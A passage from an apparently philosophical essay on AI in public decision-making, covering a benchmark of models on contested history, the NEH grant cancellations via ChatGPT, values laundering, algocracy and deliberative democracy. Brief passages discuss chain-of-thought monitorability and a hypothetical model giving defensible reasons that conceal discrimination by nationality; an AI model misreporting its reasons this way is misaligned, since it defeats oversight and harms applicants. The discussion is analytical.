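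The objection is weaker against the assistants themselves. Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge that bad history and uncritical readers existed long before AI, but reply that the assistants make matters worse because they are, for now, more opaque and more prone to error than human experts. If the accuracy assumption is true, the point about error no longer applies. Even then, one could object that part of the value of history lies in people doing it, a possibility Finn and Khosrowi raise but do not pursue.

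Governments have a more practical reason to care about accuracy. An official who asks an AI assistant what an earlier parliament intended by a law will get a paragraph with references that looks like a record. Some of it will be interpretation, and the official can't easily tell which part.

### Five hundred contested events

Ortu and colleagues tested how language models handle disputed history. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account based on a distortion that a government or ideological movement has promoted. They used a language model to turn each event into eleven realistic prompts, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a policy brief and a museum label. Five medium-sized models answered the resulting 5,500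 prompts. Three AI judges compared each response with both accounts and decided whether it was closer to the factual one.

Most responses to neutral requests passed. A majority of judges failed 10.6% of the responses from Grok-3-mini, the best of the five models, and 31.6% of those from Mistral-7B, the worst. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures endorsed the revisionist account outright. Far more often, the model left out or softened the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. The paper gives the example of a response that calls a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Models failed most often on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often on fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. This is probably because short or ceremonial texts force a model to select among facts, and the models selected badly more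 often than they invented things.

The researchers also wrote requests that pushed for the revisionist version, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations. The failure rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. Ortu and colleagues regard this as a serious lack of robustness. That may be a little harsh, since a request for a patriotic speech is a request for advocacy, and a human speechwriter would probably supply it. The result is still worrying for governments, because an official can get the version of events they want by asking for it, and a colleague who sees only the finished text won't know how the official phrased the request.

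The exact percentages deserve caution. No professional historians helped build the dataset or judge the responses. One of the five sample entries is headed "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account gives 1968 as the launch date. Seven countries supply 84.2% of the events. Iran's failure rate of 52.7%, the highest, is based on a single event. Guinea's 38.4% is based on fifty events, so it is more informative, and it fits the researchers' suggestion that models do worse where there is little documentation in English. The five models were modest even by 2025 standards, so the study provides little evidence of how often the strongest systems of late 2026 would fail.

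A deeper limitation is that the study measures how close a response is to a reference text. Ortu and colleagues say they do not treat their accounts as definitive ground truth, although their instructions to the AI judges use that label. This hardly matters for an entry such as the Holocaust, but it matters more when the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, because the factual account then depends on its writers' choices about what to include.

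### What agreement among models shows

To check the AI judges, Ortu and colleagues asked five people to rate the same 30 responses. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.560 among the people and 0.656 among the three AI judges on the full set of responses. Agreement between the AI judges' majority verdict and the people's was 0.724. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are at least as consistent as human raters and can reliably replace them on this task.

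These two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.560 measures agreement between individuals and 0.724 measures agreement between two majorities. Taking a majority removes many individual errors. If every rater, human or AI, is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two individuals will agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A majority of five will be right about 94% of the time and a majority of three about 90%, so the two majorities will agree on about 85% of cases, even though every rater is equally accurate.

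Even a fair comparison would show consistency, not accuracy. Three copies of one model would agree perfectly but provide no more evidence than one copy. Different models learn from overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes, and they could all miss a euphemism common in English-language sources. The judges also worked from the same two reference accounts. Their agreement suggests that they compare texts in a similar way, but they could agree even if a reference account were wrong.

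Greater uniformity can even be a disadvantage. Ortu and colleagues think the human raters disagreed because some responses were ambiguous. If so, when three judges settle every ambiguity the same way, their agreement hides which responses are ambiguous, and that is useful to know. Agreement among independent sources is good evidence for the date of an explosion, but when five careful readers split three to two over whether a phrase plays down an atrocity, the split may be the most accurate thing to report.

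### The humanities grants

In 2025 American officials asked ChatGPT an interpretive question and cancelled grants partly on the basis of its answers. In early April the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and public education, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Court records confirm reports of ChatGPT's role. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, described the process in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026).

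President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and some related causes. NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. For the grants that staff had rated as not applicable, Fox pasted each short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually", with a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The two men did not read the grant applications.

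ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers, and a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses. Fox copied such answers into the termination lists, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The lists also drew on the staff ratings, and Fox had earlier searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal". Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

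Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationales showed no connection with DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The letters then went out with McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE staff had added, whereas the official in Marta's case signed for himself.

It is hard to say what an accurate answer to Fox's question would have been. Without a definition, there was no standard for judging a "yes", and almost any project about human beings relates at least slightly to diversity. Fox was asking about significance, though the word "factually" made the exercise look like a search for facts. He wanted more grants to terminate, so a "yes" served as a recommendation to terminate the grant.

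A clear definition and a perfect classifier would have produced more sensible lists, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful. McMahon accepted that some of the answers did identify themes that people associate with DEI. She held that this made no difference, because the government was funding private expression and could not withdraw the money over views it disliked and thought the grantees were expressing. She ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Although a person who had read the applications would surely have caught the plastics project, none of these grounds prohibits the use of AI or requires an official to weigh every grant. The ruling therefore supports the authorisation claim more than the official-deliberation claim.

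The government suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that she compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She ordered the government to rescind the grant termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

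### Values laundering

Values laundering means hiding value choices behind technical output. Someone makes a value choice by defining a term, setting a threshold or telling a system what to maximise. The system turns that choice into a score, a category or a ranking. An official then cites the result as a finding, and people who would have objected to the original choice no longer see it. The output may contain no errors, because it may follow exactly from the choice.

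Human experts do this too, for instance when an economist presents a preferred balance between growth and equality as the efficient policy. A general-purpose AI makes it easier, because an economist usually has to define "efficient" before calculating anything, whereas Fox got more than a thousand confident answers without defining his central term. There are also many opportunities to do it. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and designated 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

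Governments have good reasons to want help. Caputo gives the example of the latest revision to the American air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 public comments. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts written responses to public consultations into themes. The government reports that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that means 22 hours of work in total, the experts had about 1.6 seconds for each response, so they must have checked the themes and a sample of responses. That may be enough to show that the sorting was accurate.

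Accurate sorting can still affect what officials notice. Suppose Marta's city consults residents on whether to raise the income limit for rent support. Of 5,000 responses, 3,000 say that rents are too high. One, from a debt adviser, points out that the rules count a single redundancy payment as regular income, so people lose support just after losing their jobs. The tool correctly files this under "eligibility rules", along with 400 others. A councillor who receives a table of themes and totals may treat the consultation as a poll and never learn of the most useful thing anyone wrote. Nobody decided that frequency should matter more than insight, but the format of the table had that effect. (A tired official with 5,000 letters might have missed it too.)

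Drafting legislation involves more of these choices. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors had the text in front of them when they voted, and for a short ordinance with one purpose it may not matter much who wrote it. A longer bill is riskier. An AI that drafts a law giving rent support to "low-income households" has to settle whether a 22-year-old son living at home belongs to the household, and whether income means last month's or last year's, a difference that harmed many people under Robodebt. Either answer to each question could be sound law. A legislator who thinks the AI has only put her policy into legal language may not realise that part of the policy was still undecided.

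When an AI writes a draft, somebody can read it before it takes effect. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, so nobody will have that chance for the services covered. The plan's target is half of all services, but that figure doesn't measure how much judgment the government is handing over. An agent that renews a trade licence mostly applies fixed rules, while one that decides whether a family is in "exceptional hardship" has to interpret those words each time, and nobody may notice how it interprets them until someone complains.

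The remedy for values laundering is to identify the value choice and give it to someone with the right to make it. Usually that person doesn't need to read every file. Once the council has voted on what "household" means, the choice is public and most applications become questions of fact. This supports the authorisation claim. The official-deliberation claim is stronger where a law deliberately leaves a word such as "exceptional" open because lawmakers could not foresee every case.

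### Dworkin's right answers

The preceding discussion may rely too heavily on the idea that a question has a correct answer only if evidence can settle it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that interpretive questions generally have right answers, even when competent people disagree and nobody can prove which one is right.

Dworkin compared legal interpretation to a chain novel, in which each author adds a chapter to a story that others began. A new chapter has to fit what came before, and among the continuations that fit, the author should choose the one that makes the novel best. Similarly, an interpretation of the law should fit past statutes and decisions and show them in their best moral light. He imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited skill and time and can work out which interpretation of the whole legal system does this best.

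Dworkin also distinguished uncertainty from indeterminacy. A person who can't decide whether the Kyshtym explosion was mainly a failure of engineering or of secrecy is uncertain. Saying that neither reading is better is a further claim about the event, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that historians disagree.

If Dworkin is right, "accurate" has a sense in all four layers, and the accuracy assumption applies to compensation as well as to dates. Hercules begins to look like a description of a very capable AI. An instrumentalist could then argue that officials should defer to such an AI on interpretive questions too, for the same reasons as in the parole case. (Whether an AI may interpret the law in place of a judge depends partly on what a judgment is.)

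Even on Dworkin's own view, this argument has a problem, because nobody could verify that the AI had found the right answers. In the parole case, some outcomes were missing, but a claim about what an event means has no outcome to check it against. One could compare the AI's answers with those of respected historians or judges, but that would again measure only agreement.

The other difficulty is that, for Dworkin, a value judgment is true when there is an adequate case for it, not when it matches some moral fact in the way that a date matches a record. An AI's bare conclusion that the region should pay compensation is therefore of little use to an official. The AI also has to supply the argument, and somebody has to assess it. That looks like official deliberation, although one person could assess the argument once for all the families instead of starting again with each descendant.

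Some philosophers reject Dworkin's thesis. John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural-law tradition, objected that fit and moral appeal have no common scale. When one interpretation fits the past better and another is morally more attractive, he argued, asking which is best overall makes no more sense than asking which of several novels is the shortest and most romantic. If he is right, even a fully accurate AI may leave several answers standing. Choosing among them would be an exercise of power, so we would have to ask who has the right to choose, a question Estlund would ask even if Dworkin were right.

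### Showing several answers

A supporter of AI can reply that a system could present several options instead of one answer. It could set out three readings of the Kyshtym explosion with the evidence for each, or show the council what three income limits would cost and whom they would help. Caputo makes a broader version of this argument. Experts have long made government more capable but harder for outsiders to understand. He argues that AI could explain technical material in plain terms and identify the assumptions and trade-offs behind an agency's conclusions. Courts, Congress and the public could then question large records much more easily. If an AI had marked the definition of "household" as an open choice, it would have exposed a value judgment that a human drafter might have hidden.

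Caputo does not expect this to happen without legal changes. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and the version used. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would need to hold a new public process. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He thinks agencies could build the basic arrangement with current technology if they tested it for each use, but he considers it more speculative that AI could check whether an agency's reasoning is correct. Such a file would have helped the NEH grantees, because the government's first version of the record in their case contained 27 documents and did not mention ChatGPT.

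An AI should give one answer on a fact that the evidence settles, and several where informed people can defend different readings. A memorial text that gave equal space to the explosion and to the official denial of it would be worse than one that stated what happened. Ortu and colleagues counted false balance as a failure, and it made up 44.7% of the failing responses from Grok-3-mini, the model that failed least often overall. Somebody has to decide which questions the evidence settles, and people who deny well-documented atrocities will claim that the evidence for them is still open to different readings.

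A list of options also leaves some out. If the AI offers income limits of €1,500, €1,600 and €1,700, most councillors will choose one of these, and few will ask about €2,200 or whether rent support should depend on income at all. It would help to ask another system for the strongest omitted option, and to let opposition parties and tenants' groups question the AI themselves, since they have a motive to look for what is missing.

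Even if the AI's list of options is very good, the council still has to choose. A council that debates three limits and votes for one has deliberated, probably with better information than it would have had without the list. (Many philosophers think citizens should also settle such conflicts of value by reasoning with one another.) If the council's members always approve whichever option the AI puts first, the list has changed very little, and they are in much the same position as the official who signed Marta's letter.

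## Whether citizens must be able to understand and take part

Danaher argued in 2016 that an AI system can threaten legitimacy simply because the people whose cases it decides have no idea how it works, even if a council voted for it and it gets every case right. He calls this kind of government "algocracy". In an algocracy, algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so structure and constrain how people take part in them. He uses the word neutrally, without implying that machines have seized power.

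His argument concerns opacity, which he separates from hiddenness. Hiddenness means that governments and companies collect and use people's data covertly, without their consent. This is a privacy issue, and there was already a good deal of law on it when he wrote. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years. Opacity means that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. Even if the housing agency had asked Marta's permission for every item of data it held, she might still be unable to find out why those data led to a refusal.

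The argument itself is short:

1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate procedures.

Danaher gives the example of "chaotic storage", which Amazon adopted in some large warehouses. Warehouses traditionally kept books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new worker could soon find things. Under chaotic storage, every item gets a barcode and an algorithm assigns it to any shelf with room. This wastes less and turns over stock faster, but workers filling orders need an algorithm to plot their route because no human could keep track of all the barcodes and shelf space. Danaher thinks public administration could gradually change in the same way, as agencies adopt new systems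 for their good results and each system is a little harder to follow than the last.

The warehouse example shows how people stop understanding a process better than it shows why that is wrong, since few people think warehouse workers have a right to understand the shelving. The storage rule is also very simple. There are too many items for people to keep track of, but anyone could still check where a particular book is. A benefits system with published rules and a million files would be opaque only in this mild way.

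Danaher argues that citizens must understand more than the purpose of the software a state uses. If a tax agency uses software to find likely evaders, citizens must be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors that lead it to pick someone, though not every detail, if the state is to respect them as moral equals. He gives three reasons why agencies will find this hard to provide. First, companies protect their software as a trade secret, and governments keep theirs secret so that people cannot game it. Second, machine learning systems derive their own rules from data, and programmers often cannot explain a particular output. Third, new software usually runs on top of older software, so a result may depend on how many parts interact.

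### Resisting the systems or adapting to them

One response is to stop using such systems. The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise the problem and even to sabotage the technology. Danaher doubts this would work, because the devices that collect the data are everywhere and people hardly notice them any more. He also doubts it would be right, because understaffed tax agencies miss evasion that algorithms can detect, and the lost revenue would have paid for public services.

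The systems may even be fairer than human officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials, and he suspects that some of the majority's unease about automation comes from losing a bias in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software. But he thinks careful designers could reduce those biases.

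This makes his first premise weaker than it sounds. If greater accuracy or fairness can make up for less comprehension, then comprehension is one consideration among several, and a procedure could be legitimate even if citizens understood rather little of it.

Danaher then considers four ways to keep the systems and preserve participation. The most familiar is human review. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, for example, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher objects that people cannot review reasoning that nobody understands. If the law allowed only systems that humans can interpret, most citizens and judges would still need experts to interpret them. They would rarely have the confidence to challenge the experts' explanations, so epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, would replace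 rule by algorithm.

Two other proposals would strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or brain implants might improve people's reasoning, an idea Danaher himself had defended in 2013, but even the most capable person cannot follow a process that sorts billions of data points. Citizens might also record the authorities with cameras and other devices, which advocates call "sousveillance", or watching from below. A recording of the official who signed Marta's letter would show that he never opened her file, but not how the software reached its recommendation.

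The last proposal is to give everyone an algorithm of their own to help them understand the others. Danaher objects that the benefits of data go mainly to organisations large enough to collect it, and that people who cannot build an assistant depend on whoever does. He also draws a lesson from chess. At the time, teams of humans and computers were playing the best chess, but top-ranked players could be poor partners, because they second-guessed the computer too much. If the way to succeed with an assistant is to defer to it, a population of people with assistants may understand less than before. (He briefly considers merging human minds with the machines, and doubts whether there would still be individual citizens afterwards.)

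He thinks the most viable solution may be to restrict agencies by law to systems that expert humans can understand, and also to use enhancement to bring everyone else up to the experts' level. He ends pessimistically because nobody knows whether the enhancement will arrive in time.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov objects, in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of rights and duties. For example, a minister who keeps her reasons secret may be hiding a bribe, and people who don't know her reasons can't easily exercise a right to challenge them. But software does not take bribes, and it is odd to accuse it of neglecting its duties. Volkov therefore thinks that the standards for human government apply with less force to algorithms, and that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

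The claim that opacity matters through its effects is persuasive, but the further claim about algorithms seems to work only for a machine that governs with no people behind it. A housing agency that buys software is still a public body with duties to Marta. If the law entitles her to reasons and the agency cannot get any from its system, the agency has violated her right. A defender of Danaher could therefore restate the first premise to say that agencies may not use systems whose opacity prevents them from giving people what they are owed. This version is narrower, since a city probably violates nobody's rights by using an inscrutable model to predict which water pipes will burst, though it may well do so by using one to refuse rent support.

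### The cost of understanding

A system can exclude most people in practice even if it is open to everyone in principle. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council announces the meeting widely and admits anyone, but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. The council has followed the charter's wording but defeated its purpose, because most people cannot get to the meeting.

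Chomanski thinks publishing an algorithm can be similar, because learning to read one takes time and money. People also have little incentive to learn, because a single vote rarely changes a policy and most voters don't expect to encounter, say, a system that assesses the risk of child abuse. Those who do encounter it may be the least able to afford the training.

So far this supports Danaher, but Chomanski then compares opaque software with the officials that countries actually have. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and whose verdicts vary with her hunger, her prejudices and her wish to please the nobles. An adviser begins to examine the same evidence and give her opinions on guilt without explaining them. Independent auditors find that her verdicts are more accurate with this advice.

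Suppose that with experience a judge develops a feel for cases that she can't put into words, and it makes her more accurate. Chomanski expects people to welcome this, even though she can no longer explain some of her verdicts. But she could become just as accurate by deferring to an algorithmic adviser whenever they disagree. Chomanski sees no relevant difference between the two, so if people accept unexplained skill in a judge, they should also accept a judge's deference to an unexplained algorithm that is equally accurate.

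In the story, the queen's subjects have reason to trust the adviser only because reliable auditors have counted her mistakes, and nobody can fully do that for a parole board. The audit also covers the adviser's opinions in general, so it doesn't show whether she is right in a particular case. An innocent defendant who is convicted without being given reasons has nothing to argue against, however rare wrongful convictions are.

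Chomanski adds that real voters may have little to lose, because most already know very little about how government makes decisions. This seems to overlook the people who scrutinize decisions on others' behalf. Few people read court judgments, but journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians do, and everyone else benefits from their attention. They can't provide that protection if nobody can understand the algorithm.

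### When a system can give its reasons

When Danaher wrote, algorithms in government typically produced little more than a score or a label. A language model can write Marta a letter in plain words, in her own language, and answer her questions about it at any hour. This weakens his second premise considerably. She needs no training to read the letter, so the helicopter problem mostly disappears. She could also give the letter to her own AI assistant and ask whether the agency had applied the rules properly, which makes the personal algorithm a much more realistic proposal than it was in 2016. She would still depend on the company that built the assistant.

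An explanation has to be true as well as clear. It is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision, and how likely that is depends on how engineers have built the system. If ordinary software adds up Marta's income and a language model only puts the result into a letter, an auditor can check the letter against the calculation. If a separate machine learning model scores her application and the language model explains the score, the explanation comes from a system that did not make the decision and may have no access to the computation that did. It could easily cite something in her file that would have been a sensible reason but made no difference. If the language model itself decides, it can generate an explanation when asked, but nothing guarantees that this text describes how it arrived at the decision.

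Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is one way to look for the actual reasons for an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this opportunity fragile, because changes in how developers build and train models could make the steps less informative. A government should therefore not expect explanations to become easier to verify just because the answers get better.

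Auditors can also test explanations without relying on the model's own account. They could take 1,000 applications, change only the postcode in each, and run both versions. If 70 decisions changed and none of the letters mentioned postcodes, the auditors would have good evidence that the letters left out a factor that affected decisions. They would need to repeat the runs, since some models give different answers to the same question, and they would detect only the factors they thought to change.

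Nobody can rerun a human official in this way, and officials' own explanations are not very reliable. Chomanski cites a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer, who found that the reasons judges give for their sentences are a poor guide to what influenced them. In one of the studies they reviewed, judges deciding on bail mentioned a complex set of factors and always said they had considered the person's ties to the community, but they followed the prosecutors' recommendations. Anyone who rejects AI because its stated reasons may not be the real ones should worry about these judges too, although a flaw in a widely used model affects every office that uses it, not just one courtroom.

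For some decisions, faithfulness hardly matters. Marta's household income is €1,430 a month and the limit is €1,400, which justifies the refusal whatever went on inside the software. But suppose the agency also has a hardship fund that can help 60 families, and 100 qualify. The model might give each of the 40 families it turns down a true and lawful reason, such as having fewer children than other applicants, even though nationality actually decided who lost. The scheme would be discriminatory, but no family could discover this from its own letter, because the reason given there would be defensible.

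### Reasons owed to the public

Cases like the hardship fund suggest that officials owe reasons to the public as well as to each applicant. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022) argue that efficiency and accuracy are not enough for democratic legitimacy. They appeal to a principle of publicity, which gives people access to the government's reasons for its decisions. They distinguish this from transparency, which gives people information about how the government makes decisions. If the agency published its model's code and millions of parameters, a citizen could study them without learning why Marta's application failed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises the requirement as being able to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way accessible to the people it affects.

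Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people with power over others have a duty to explain their decisions. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise more power over more lives. Such power may do good, but it is in tension with individual liberty, with citizens' standing as equals and with a community's control of its own affairs, so it must meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority. Lazar adds that meeting these standards in secret is not enough, because reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that they are governed legitimately. They can do so only if the powerful explain their decisions.

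The duty is therefore owed to the political community. Even if Marta accepted her refusal without complaint, the agency would still owe other citizens an account of how it treats applicants. In Lazar's view, whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience needs it for. Marta needs to know which figure to dispute, while citizens need to judge whether the agency has the right to use the system and is using it properly. This also partly answers the point about ignorant voters, since competent citizens must be able to find this out but need not all do so.

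Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what kind of explanation would give citizens power over these systems. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, identifies what would have changed the result, such as a household income €30 lower. It is easy to understand, and engineers can produce it without revealing how the model works. Pamuk argues that it also makes people dependent on the state. She imagines a child protection algorithm that might advise parents to move house or start mental health treatment to get their child back. They would have little choice but to obey, and no way to find out why it would help. The advice would make them better able to get what they want, but only by giving the state more power over how they live.

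Full technical disclosure is not much better in her view, because it mainly empowers AI experts from private companies. She proposes a system-level justification. Officials would explain in ordinary language how a system distributes benefits and burdens across the population, and defend that distribution by standards that people have settled through politics. For the hardship fund, officials would have to account for who got the money, and this would reveal the discrimination.

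People may still reject the standards an algorithm applies. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns argues that citizens cannot be expected to abide by an algorithm whose standards of evidence or value they may reasonably not endorse. He also argues that an organisation must have some way to account satisfactorily for its system. For this he looks to public reason, the idea that people who exercise power must justify it on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. This is close to Estlund's requirement and raises the same disputes about who counts as reasonable.

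Explanations also affect perceived legitimacy, which is Abiri's main subject. He cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them clearly. Abiri does not think an agency must be able to analyse every output in detail. He suggests that it could publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer to review decisions. These proposals are sensible, but public acceptance is a poor test of an explanation, because a fluent false one might reassure Marta as well as a true one.

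### A system with nothing hidden

Suppose the housing agency solves all these problems. Its new system follows a two-page rulebook that most residents can understand. Each letter sets out the figures and the steps, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Auditors confirm that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the decisions. The agency publishes who receives support and who does not, and defends the pattern in public. Its answers are correct, and no official reads the files.

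The objection that citizens cannot understand the decisions does not count against this system. Marta can check her income and the limit for herself, and other citizens can judge whether the agency is treating people properly. Because her rule is so simple, this requires little new technology, and a spreadsheet would almost be enough.

Danaher's first premise also requires participation, but in his argument people lose the chance to take part largely because they can no longer follow what is happening. Residents who understand the two pages can still criticise them, campaign to change them and point out a wrong figure in their own file. They cannot get a person to consider their application before the agency decides it. If participation requires that, the problem is not opacity, and the same complaint applies to an official who signs refusals without reading them. Someone who still thinks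 Marta's refusal lacks something must find the fault elsewhere, perhaps in how the city arrived at the two pages, or in the fact that no person took responsibility for applying them to her.

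## Whether citizens must reason with one another

Suppose nobody in Marta's city ever discussed the two-page rulebook. The council asked an AI system for the fairest rent support rules and adopted its answer in a single vote. The rules are fair, residents can understand them, and the agency applies them correctly. Deliberative democrats would still object, because they think a rule binds people legitimately only if those people have had a chance to argue with one another about it.

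### The argument from justification

The best-known source of this view is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a legally organised discussion among free and equal people. Threats, money and rank should not decide the outcome.

Habermas described politics as running on two tracks rather than as a single discussion among all citizens, as Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. On the informal track, people in cafés, unions, newspapers and protest movements discover problems and work out reasons, with no pressure to decide anything. On the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies turn the resulting opinion into binding decisions and justify them to the public. We can presume that those decisions are reasonable as long as the formal institutions respond to the informal debate.

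The philosopher Cristina Lafont has developed the idea further, most fully in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws coerce people who have an equal right to make them.
2. Coercing such people is legitimate only if they can come to accept the law for reasons of their own, and do not merely obey it.
3. Citizens disagree about values, so nobody can offer the others suitable reasons without hearing their actual objections and answering them.
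4. Legitimate laws therefore require citizens to justify them to one another.

The third premise separates politics from science. Scientists can ignore views that the evidence refuted long ago, and they reach the truth faster by doing so. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to critics, Lafont argues that citizens are not free to choose whom to argue with in this way, because they owe a justification to everyone they coerce. She draws an analogy to a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother may be certain he is wrong, but she still owes him an answer to his concerns, since otherwise he can only obey.

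In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont writes that citizens can accept a decision as reasonable, and therefore legitimate, even if they think it is mistaken. She also counts sit-ins and demonstrations as deliberation when they help people form a considered opinion. She says no argument could have convinced white Americans of the extent of police brutality the way the video of George Floyd's killing did.

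### What a correct answer lacks

Lafont's main objection to rule by experts is that it demands "blind deference". A person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what she would have chosen if she had thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about housing finance and backs a party because it shares her values does not.

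On this definition, relying on an accurate AI can still require blind deference. Goodin (2020) argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that there are many reasonable ways to rely on other people's judgment. One of his examples is a citizen who accepts the results of majority voting because she has concluded that it is the procedure most likely to produce correct answers. Lafont replies that this citizen has used her judgment in choosing whom to follow but still defers blindly, because a correct decision might conflict with everything she values. The same would be true of a citizen who trusted an AI because of its record.

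Goodin asks what happens if a citizen values being correct above all else. Lafont answers that nobody can adopt a conclusion as her own just by learning that it is probably right. Suppose the AI recommends an income limit of €1,500 for rent support. That limit might be right because poor families have a claim to decent housing, or because evictions cost the city more than rent support does. Only the first reason suggests that the city should also help people whose eviction would cost it nothing. A resident who knows only that €1,500 is correct can obey the rule, but she can't tell what else she would have to accept.

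This is a good objection to an AI that gives only a verdict, but it is weaker against one that also gives its argument. A resident could reason about the rule without speaking to anyone else, by reading the argument, testing it against her other beliefs and accepting it.

Other people are needed because some residents will read the argument and reject it, and someone has to answer them. An AI could do this patiently and at any hour, but Lafont's duty falls on the people who impose the rule. A minister can explain a policy through a spokesperson only if she stands by the explanation and is prepared to change the policy if it turns out to be a bad one. If the AI answers every objection and no councillor learns what the objections were, they cannot lead to any change in the policy.

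Pressly (2026) argues in a workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, that an AI cannot be a full partner in democratic deliberation. Two citizens who argue could have been in each other's position, and both have to live under the result, whereas a chatbot is a tool that its user can close. Living under the result seems the most important point here, since a neighbour who argues for a lower limit may need rent support herself one day. But people can still use a chatbot to prepare for an argument with that neighbour.

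### Equal power without discussion

Other defenders of democracy start from equality, and it is less clear that their arguments require citizens to reason with one another. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people's interests differ, that everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, and that justice must treat people as equals in a way they can see. If only some people decide, the others have good reason to think their interests count for less. Giving everyone an equal say avoids this. The philosopher Niko Kolodny bases democracy on an objection to social inferiority. He argues that nobody should be subject to another person's greater power, and that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions protects people from this.

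Neither argument seems to require deliberation for its own sake. If a town voted by secret ballot without discussing the question, its people would still have equal power over the result. Discussion matters as a means to equal influence, because people who cannot find out what a proposal would do to them, or cannot reach an audience, have less influence than others in practice. Equality therefore requires fair access to whatever debate takes place, but it does not obviously require anyone to be persuaded.

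Christiano's argument holds up fairly well against the objection that both arguments would permit rule by AI because everyone under it would be equally powerless. Residents cannot see that an AI gives their interests equal weight in the way they can see that each of them has one vote. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) draw on both philosophers and put the requirement in terms of control. They hold that every use of state power should ultimately be subject to a decision procedure to which each citizen has an equal right to contribute, so equal powerlessness would not be enough.

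The two kinds of argument therefore lead to different conclusions about the city that adopted the AI's rulebook without debate. If residents elected the council fairly and can replace it, an egalitarian has little to object to. A deliberative democrat would say that nobody has yet justified the rules to the people who must live under them.

### A perfect simulation

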